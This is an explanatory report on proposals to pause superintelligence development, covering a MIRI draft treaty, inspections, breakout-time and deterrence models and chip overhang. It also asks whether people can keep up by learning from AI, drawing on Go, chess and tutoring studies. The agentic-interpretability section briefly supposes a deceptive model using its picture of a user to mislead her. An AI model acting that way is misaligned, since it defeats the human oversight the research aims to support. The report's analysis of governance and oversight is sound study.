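As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against a project if it had credible evidence that the project was aimed at superintelligence. These could include sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

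Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. China would be very unlikely to accept an American air strike on one of its data centres as a legitimate inspection measure, even under an agreement it had signed. If the United States or China caught the other cheating, resuming its own AI development would be a more credible punishment.

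### The missile inspections of 1987

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The treaty let each side inspect the other for 13 years, with up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first, the same number as in MIRI's draft.

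Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The inspectors couldn't enter the factory, but they could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and x-ray some of those vehicles. The x-rays mattered because the Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that looked similar to a banned one from the outside.

These inspections show that bitter rivals can let each other's officials live beside a secret military site for years. But AI inspectors would have a harder job. The treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one proved a breach. Under MIRI's draft, companies may own thousands of chips, and a breach depends on how they use them. A missile also had to leave the factory by road or rail, but a model can leave a data centre through a cable. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder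 to count than planes or missiles.

The IAEA's work is a closer match, because its inspectors check that countries use permitted nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They monitor more than 700 facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The comparison is limited because AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied.

The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it with a new missile. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, before that missile appeared. An AI pause lasting decades would need inspections throughout.

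### What weakens control of chips

Chips are a usable control point because so few companies can make the best ones. Besides TSMC, the industry depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns. It also depends on the two or three companies that dominate the market for the special memory AI chips need. Officials could inspect these few suppliers much more easily than every programmer's computer.

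*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose this advantage. Barnett co-wrote MIRI's draft, so the paper is a closer look at the same plan, not an independent test of it.

Smugglers could move chips without leaving sales records. Governments that expected a ban might secretly stockpile chips, and armed forces might refuse to show theirs to foreign inspectors. China is also building its own chip industry. Even a small gap in the register could matter, because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. If a country declared 99% of ten million chips, the remaining 100,000 might be enough to train one.

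Developers might also learn to train a model across many small sites. If 12 clusters of 16 H100s could work together without losing speed, they could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about two months, although each cluster would be too small to require registration. The draft bans such training, but inspectors would have to detect it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between them.

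Barnett thinks that four of the 15 dangers in the paper are reversible, six are difficult to reverse and five are almost impossible to reverse. Governments' refusal to accept inspections is reversible, because a new leader could agree to them. Better algorithms are almost impossible to reverse, and so are dangerous models, even if their developers never release them.

A dangerous model is hard to control because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A company may need 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable disk. The company could delete its copy but couldn't prove that no others existed, so inspectors would have to watch even small clusters to make sure that nobody was using the model.

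Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models didn't obviously have this ability. METR's study of Anthropic makes that harder to believe, because its researchers tentatively attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. A pause that began now might therefore have to restrict how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would make it much more intrusive.

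Barnett recommends that governments act soon, because there may be no way to tell when they have waited too long. Taken alone, that argument could justify almost any restriction at any time. It is more convincing as a reason for modest preparations, such as finding out where the chips are, than for an immediate halt.

### Breakout time

If a country secretly breaks a pause, the others have to find out and respond before it makes a decisive advance. The time it needs to make that advance is called breakout time. Breakout time gets shorter if computing power keeps growing during the pause, even if every country obeys the rules.

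Suppose that a secret advance would take 64 weeks when the pause begins, that the available computing power doubles every year, and that research speeds up in proportion. After one year the same advance would take 32 weeks, and after five years only 2. Inspectors who needed three months to find a secret project would be fast enough after two years, when the advance would take 16 weeks, but too slow after three, when it would take 8.

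Research may speed up by less than this, because researchers can't always make good use of extra chips. If research speed grew only with the square root of computing power, then after five years the advance would still take about 11 weeks.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of this problem. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year.

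If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's existing work, which Gan calls diffusion. At first, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress, but there is less left to learn as the gap closes. This means the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, even though it is only six months behind. In a simpler version where the follower's own research speed is constant,

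**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ**

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the initial ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research. If δ is 13.2% and *u* is 3.9, catching up takes about 12 months.

In the full model, the follower's research gets faster as its computing power grows. The follower catches up in 8.6 months if it starts cheating a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it starts after two years. An observer who compared the two countries' best models would see the same gap throughout.

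### How long would inspections deter cheating?

Gan then asks when both countries would choose to keep the pause. In the main example, a kept pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2. If the other country catches the cheating in time, it resumes development, and both get 1 from the resulting race.

Let *p* be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

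**p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5**

This holds if *p* is at least 32%. Inspections can therefore deter a country even if they would probably fail to catch it. But as breakout time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to have the same chance of catching it, which costs more. A country will spend at most 1.5 on inspections, because the pause is worth 1.5 more to it than a race.

With Gan's costs, the two countries can afford to deter cheating only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. The time it needs falls below 6.9 months in month 19. The next table shows how other assumptions change the result for a planned pause of 36 months.

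| Assumption | Last month in which inspections are worth their cost |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worth it |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
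| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worth it |

In the main example, the agreement would fail well before the end of Plan A's five-year pause. The last row shows that an agreement between near equals would need better inspections from the start. But if inspections cost half as much, two countries with equal computing power could begin a pause, though it might not last long.

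The exact months mean little, because Gan chose the values of peace, racing and cheating for illustration and took several other numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The model also treats overtaking a paused leader as decisive, but a leader that restarted after the full 36 months would still be the first to reach the model's highest level of AI. Cheating would then benefit the follower only if a temporary lead was valuable in itself, for instance in a war.

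A 32% chance of detection may also be far too low for a government that fears extinction. It is enough to deter a rational rival, but a rival that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time.

Gan's result changes further when the model uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of danger, which give racing from the start an 80% chance of catastrophe. Such a dangerous race gives countries a strong reason to want a pause, but it can also make the pause harder to enforce. If the leader caught the follower cheating early in the pause, it would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to resume would not be credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, but at the usual cost of inspections the agreement holds only until month 10.4.

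Of the assumptions, the growth of computing power would be the easiest for governments to change. Gan treats it as given, but MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council limit the production of new chips and would ban research into better ones. If computing power stopped growing, breakout time would stop shrinking. Destroying existing chips and factories could extend it to a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

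### What happens when a pause ends?

Chips that pile up during a pause create an overhang, which could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3x a year during a five-year ban on large training runs, it would be about 390 times as large at the end. Companies could then skip several generations of models and train one far more capable than any that people had studied. Ideas that researchers couldn't test during the ban would add to the jump.

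Safety research during the pause could still make this less dangerous than never pausing. In Gan's main scenario, a two-year pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. But the scenario assumes that the first country to reach the highest level of AI somehow removes the danger from the other country's AI. If both countries go on to reach that level, the same pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 79%.

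Limiting chip production would reduce the overhang and make breakout time shrink more slowly. Governments could also end the pause by raising the limit on training a little at a time and testing the new models at each step.

### Objections to a full halt

A halt would deprive people of the possible benefits of more capable AI, including cures for diseases. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a halt that delayed it by ten years would lead to 60 million more deaths, about 0.7% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent every death, the reduction would have to exceed 7 points. People who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more may therefore accept a halt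 that others would consider a terrible waste.

MIRI's draft preserves existing models and many specialised ones, so people would lose only later improvements in general AI. They would give up much less under Plan A. In its scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the introduction to Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," but people who want AI to advance as fast as possible have still criticised the plan.

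According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that stops both countries. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would still lose its technological lead under their draft. China might also find it easier to cheat, because American journalists, courts and employees can expose a secret project in ways that their Chinese counterparts often can't. The offer of asylum to whistleblowers would reduce this difference, but it would help only those who managed to leave the country.

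A halt might also make democratic governments more authoritarian. Officials would register computers, question researchers and decide what scientists could publish or teach. American courts might not allow this. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Scher and colleagues reply that Americans already accept intrusive inspections where the danger is great enough. Two government inspectors are based at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without an inspector present. These officials inspect reactors and meat rather than ideas, so a closer precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But the biologists agreed voluntarily, and AI researchers have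 much more money at stake than they did.

They also reply that an unrestrained race could be worse for freedom, because superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This will persuade only someone who thinks that superintelligence is coming and that its makers could control it. Scher and colleagues doubt that the makers could control it, so their case for intrusive enforcement depends mainly on the risk of extinction.

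Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI without anyone noticing. This objection is the hardest to answer. Barnett replies that a government would struggle to recruit many of the best researchers for a secret project without their absence attracting attention. New methods also need testing, and Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that the most valuable ones may show their benefits only on large numbers of chips, which inspectors are more likely to find.

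Both replies are weaker if AI systems can do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need very few people. The technical body could test the models that developers were still allowed to train, and lower the limits if those models were improving too quickly. But if a dangerous model could run or train on a home computer, governments would have to monitor people's homes, which Scher and colleagues do not want. Their draft could therefore delay superintelligence for a long time but not prevent it forever.

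### Where politics stands

The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" want governments to prepare for a slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate halt, but the mechanism they want for slowing development would need much the same inspections as a halt. Their support is useful because inspectors would depend on employees like them to report cheating.

Many Americans would go further. In Future of Life Institute polling cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban, but Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports its findings. People who support waiting for proof of safety may still not accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

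In late September, CBS News and the Associated Press reported that President Trump had again ruled out a slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Earlier that month he had insisted "we are leading China, and all others", according to Rendall and colleagues. When the MIRI paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still acknowledged there was no political will for their agreement.

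Even so, the two governments have begun to talk. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November.

Neither the United States nor China has promised to limit its AI development. A hotline for incidents would still be useful during a pause, because a government that detected suspicious activity could ask about it before assuming the worst. MIRI's researchers include hotlines among the steps they think governments could take immediately. They also want countries with large AI industries to tell each other where their biggest data centres are, and to fund trials of ways to monitor them. If the United States and China took those two steps, that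 would be much better evidence of serious preparation for a pause than a hotline would be.

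## Faster human learning: can people keep up by learning from AI?

Faster human learning acts on people, whereas refusal, mediation and pauses act on AI or the companies that build it. It can only change how far people fall behind. It can't slow AI's improvement, because it doesn't take away any of the inputs developers need, and it might even speed that improvement up, since some of the people who learn faster will be AI researchers.

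That distance matters because people can't supervise an AI system they don't understand, which is why OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that rise with human abilities.

### The gap between AI and people

We can write the distance as a simple difference:

**gap = AI ability − human ability**

The gap between AI and people shrinks only while people improve faster than AI. Suppose AI scores 100 on some scale and people score 80. If AI gains 15 points a year and people gain 1, the gap grows from 20 points to 90 in five years. If AI tutors helped people improve three times as fast, the gap would still grow to 80.

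If AI stopped improving, people who gained 3 points a year would catch up in about seven years, while people who gained 1 point a year would need 20 years. Faster learning therefore helps people catch up much more during a pause than without one.

People also have to learn one at a time, and every child starts from nothing. A developer that improves a model can run thousands of copies of the better version the same day, while a teacher who learns something new still has to teach it to her students.

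But people may not need to close the gap completely. Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one, and a mathematician can find a mistake in a proof she could not have written. People might therefore be able to supervise systems somewhat more capable than themselves. Nobody knows how large a gap they could manage, and the limit probably differs from task to task.

### What Go players gained

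The board game Go is the best test so far of whether people can keep up by learning from AI. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Professionals have recorded their games for decades, so researchers can compare how they played before and after the match.

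Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a later program that also plays far better than any person, to choose its own move in each position. KataGo then estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the player's. A player's score for the move is

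**100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)**

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97%.

Scores changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also became more inventive. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not previously recorded. Before the new programs arrived, these novel moves were about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6.

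The best evidence that AI, rather than something else, caused Go players to improve after 2016 comes from players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which these players did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) concludes that people learn more from AI when they can see its reasoning. The study compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players with the moves AI would have made. The players hardly improved while they could see only AlphaGo's moves. They improved after October 2017, when free programs such as Leela Zero began to show how they rated each alternative and how they expected the game to continue. However, these programs also let players practise against AI as much as they liked, and the study can't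 separate the effect of practice from the effect of seeing the AI's reasoning.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found that professionals played better after the programs came out, in a study of 750,990 moves by 1,242 players. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of their moves rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points within two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

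The programs improved much faster. Players measure strength with Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,400 points stronger than the version that had beaten Lee 19 months earlier.

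A rating gap of 1,285 points implies that the best human would win about one game in 1,600, although ratings for people and programs are only roughly comparable. Professionals got better but still fell further behind. Their improvement levelled off with most of the gap remaining, so they might never have caught up even if programmers had stopped improving Go programs in 2017.

### Did the players understand what they copied?

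Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved by memorising the programs' moves without understanding them. About 40% of all moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although nearly every game had reached a sequence new to the records by move 21. Players also replied better just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence should no longer have helped.

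*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a response by a competitive Go player, argues that these tests are based on a misunderstanding of how people memorise Go. Players learn joseki, standard sequences for one corner or side, rather than whole boards. Early in the game these areas hardly affect one another, so a board can be new even though every part of it is familiar. One of the author's practice games reached a position that wasn't in the records on move 7, but up to move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

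Early in a game, more than ten moves are often almost equally good, so a player who rejects a program's first choice may still be playing a move learned from the same program.

The author's main objection is that the improvement disappears after move 60. Shin and colleagues studied only the first 60 moves because earlier work had found that players learned from AI mainly in that part of the game. But a full game lasts about 240 moves, and the author considers the later moves much more decisive. Players who really understood the new openings ought to play better later in the game too.

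This is a strong objection, but the measure could have missed some later improvement. The author points out in an appendix that the estimated chance of winning hardly changes once one player is far ahead. Mistakes and good moves are therefore hard to see late in many games. Other evidence does suggest that players copy AI moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017.

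A memorised move wins games as well as one the player understands. But someone who supervises AI has to judge situations nobody has prepared her for, where memorised answers would help much less.

### Students who let the program play

Vazquez Nuñez (2026), in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, describes a more serious problem from several years of teaching at an online Go school. The school's league had no ratings or prizes, but Vazquez Nuñez estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually. Typically, a student who was stuck on a difficult move glanced at a program already running on a second screen. Others wanted to look good in front of the school.

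The students usually said that they were still making the decisions and improving. Vazquez Nuñez thinks they were wrong, and compares them to mathematics students who can follow every line of a proof but discover in the exam that they can't solve a simple new problem. Students don't find out how little they have learned while the answer is on the screen.

Vazquez Nuñez offers the essay as an impression from experience, not as proof, and a teacher can only guess how many students secretly used AI. The essay's point about move 60 comes from the same writer's earlier analysis, so it does not independently confirm that players have stopped improving. More encouragingly, Vazquez Nuñez observes that simple camera checks stopped almost all cheating in important online tournaments, although a determined cheat could easily have got around them. If people depend on AI mainly out of convenience, modest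 rules may be enough to make them think for themselves.

Some players learn from AI, but the benefit seems to depend on how they use it. *Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (Gao, 2025) summarises a 2024 study of chess players by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert. Players benefited from a program's feedback after a loss, but feedback after a win made them worse. Stronger players asked for feedback after losses more often than weaker players did, so AI helped them more.

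### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

Chess players usually learn from a program by asking it about a particular position. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find general ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, and teach them to some of the world's best players.

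Before each move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that were consistently stronger along the continuation it chose than along those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They removed the 97.6% of concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because these fit human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

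In one example, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences enough that AlphaZero could give up its queen a few moves later and still have the better position.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each attempted puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

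| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

Schut and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept because four people is a very small sample. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The experiment had no comparison group studying other difficult puzzles, which could have tested the second possibility. It also didn't measure whether the players remembered the ideas months later or won more games with them.

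The experiment is still better evidence of understanding than the Go studies, because the grandmasters had to apply each idea to positions they had not seen. But the researchers needed full access to the program and some of the world's most talented students. Chess also gives clear feedback, since a bad plan eventually loses. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare case where strategies discovered by machines have changed how people solve problems.

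### Could a model teach people to understand it?

AlphaZero could show the grandmasters its moves but couldn't discuss them. Language models can hold a conversation, and in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using this ability for interpretability, the study of how AI models work. Researchers usually examine a model's internal activity from outside, as Schut's team did. In agentic interpretability, the model helps people to understand it. It offers explanations without being asked, and over many exchanges it infers what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user comes to understand the model better.

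Suppose a chess player is good at sacrifices but struggles to plan in quiet positions. A model that had learned this from talking with her could set her puzzles slightly too hard to solve alone and help her through them. She could ask why her move failed. The model could also introduce a new word for an idea that has no human name, so they could discuss it.

The method has a serious weakness for supervising AI, because a deceptive model could use its picture of the user to mislead her more effectively. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour in such a model, and they think direct inspection may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while switching off parts of its network, then checking its explanations against what changed.

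The method is also hard to test because two people will ask different questions and get different lessons, so it is difficult to repeat an experiment or compare ways of teaching. The paper gives hypothetical examples but no evidence that people learn more this way. A good test would measure whether users get better at predicting what the model will do, since the Go students felt they were learning when they probably weren't.

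### Doing research together

People might also keep up by working alongside AI on research. In December 2025, Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, proposed this in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* as an alternative to AI that improves itself. They would train AI to work with people at every stage of research, from choosing a problem to designing experiments and analysing the results, whereas developers of self-improving AI try to remove people as soon as they can. They also want new tests of how well AI collaborates on research. AI became good at programming after developers put a lot of effort into that skill, and Weston and Foerster think the same could happen with collaboration.

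They argue that co-improvement would produce superintelligence sooner than self-improvement would, because AI cannot yet do research well enough alone. They also think it would be safer, because people could notice problems and change direction at each step. If they are right about the speed, people and AI would both become more capable, but the gap between them could still widen.

The argument that people speed up the work will fail once AI can do the research without them. Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions, but companies would then probably need a rule that also binds their competitors.

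People can also work with AI without learning from it. A researcher who accepts every experiment an AI system proposes may, like the Go students, get better results without understanding any more than before.

### Tools that give answers and tools that tutor

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Some students used GPT-4, which answered whatever they asked. Others used a tutoring version that gave hints but not the solution, and the rest had no AI.

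Gao reports that students with plain GPT-4 did 48% better than the group without AI on practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. Students with a tutoring version of GPT-4 did 127% better in practice and about the same as the group without AI on the exam.

The researchers had given the tutoring version the correct solutions, whereas plain GPT-4 got about half the problems wrong. That may explain much of the difference in practice scores. But the exam results did not depend on whether GPT-4 had been right about a topic, which suggests that students were copying its answers without thinking. The tutoring version avoided this harm, but students who used it didn't learn more than they would have without AI.

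In 2025 Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported better results from a more carefully designed tutor, in an experiment with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, which followed the instructors' solutions and went through each problem one step at a time. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after a class and 4.5 after a session with the tutor. Students therefore gained more than twice as much from the tutor, and they typically spent less time on it. But they took the test straight after the lesson, so the experiment didn't measure how much they remembered later.

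Adults at work can also finish a task without learning from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily have been chance.

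The programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored much higher than those who let it write the code. The researchers did not assign people to these approaches, so those who scored higher may simply have been more curious. Both researchers did the work with Anthropic, which sells such an assistant and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm.

Left to themselves, many people ask AI for the answer instead of working it out. Gao describes a 2024 experiment by Matthias Lehmann and colleagues with students on a programming course. When the students could copy and paste, 42% of their requests for a solution came before they had attempted the problem. Students with AI covered more topics but understood each one less well, and they were more likely to overestimate their ability.

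Experts who use AI may lose skills they already have. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. A few months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

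### Why students may choose to learn less

Students may have sensible reasons for letting AI do the work. In Gao's model, problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and a student decides how far up the scale to learn. Call that level *a*. AI can attempt problems up to level *d* and solves each with probability *p*. If the student learns less than AI can do, the two of them together solve this share of all problems:

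**(1 − p) × a + p × d**

Each extra step of learning is then worth only 1 − *p*, because it helps only where the AI makes a mistake. A student who learns beyond level *d* gets the full value of each extra step, because the AI can't solve problems above that level at all.

Suppose AI can attempt the easier half of the problems and solves 80% of those. Suppose also that learning up to level *a* takes *k* × *a*² / 2 units of effort, where *k* is lower for people who learn easily. Ana's *k* is 1.1 and Ben's is 1.3. Without AI, Ana would learn to solve 91% of all problems and Ben 77%.

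AI greatly widens a small difference between two students, Ana and Ben. With AI, Ana still learns 91%, but Ben does best to learn only 15% and leave the rest to the AI. Together, Ben and the AI solve 43% of the problems, far fewer than he would have solved without AI, but he prefers this because it saves him so much effort.

If the AI's accuracy then rises to 95%, Ana gives up too and learns only about 5%. Better AI can therefore widen the gap both by raising AI's ability and by lowering people's.

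AI can also make learning easier, which has the opposite effect. If a good tutor lowered Ben's *k* from 1.3 to 1.1 while the AI's accuracy stayed at 80%, he would learn as much as Ana. The model thus gives one reason why AI tutors have such different effects from tools that just give answers.

Teachers can also require students to do some work without AI. Gao uses a model to show how this could correct students who trust AI too much. For example, if students believe AI is right 90% of the time but the true figure is 60%, the best policy in the model is to give a third of the marks for work done without AI. If students judge AI's accuracy correctly, the best policy is to allow AI for everything.

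That last recommendation assumes that students care only about solving the most problems with the least effort. Many also enjoy a subject or want to be able to judge an AI's answers for themselves. Society also needs people who can check AI's work, which Ben ignores when deciding how much to learn. Schools that want to prepare people to supervise AI would therefore have reason to assign more work without AI than the model implies.

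### Drugs, brain implants and genetics

Some people hope to raise human ability more directly, for example with drugs. These work quickly, but their effects seem to be small. In a 2017 trial, 39 chess players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo on different occasions before playing a computer. All three drugs made them think longer about their moves and lose more games on time, and overall they did no better than with the placebo.

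Elon Musk has said that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, could eventually let people merge with AI. Neuralink put its first device into a person in January 2024. By September 2025, twelve severely paralysed people had one and used it to control computers by thought. In 2023 a Stanford team used a different implant to help a woman who had lost clear speech produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

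These devices restore abilities that people have lost, and researchers have not shown that any of them makes a healthy person think better. A faster connection to a computer also would not guarantee that a person understood what the computer sent.

Genetic selection would take much longer. Some companies already rank IVF embryos by predicted intelligence. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points. Better predictions could increase that figure, but a child conceived in late 2026 won't turn 25 until 2052. Even under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, that child would be only 13 when superintelligence arrived. Selecting embryos could therefore help people keep up only if a pause lasted decades.
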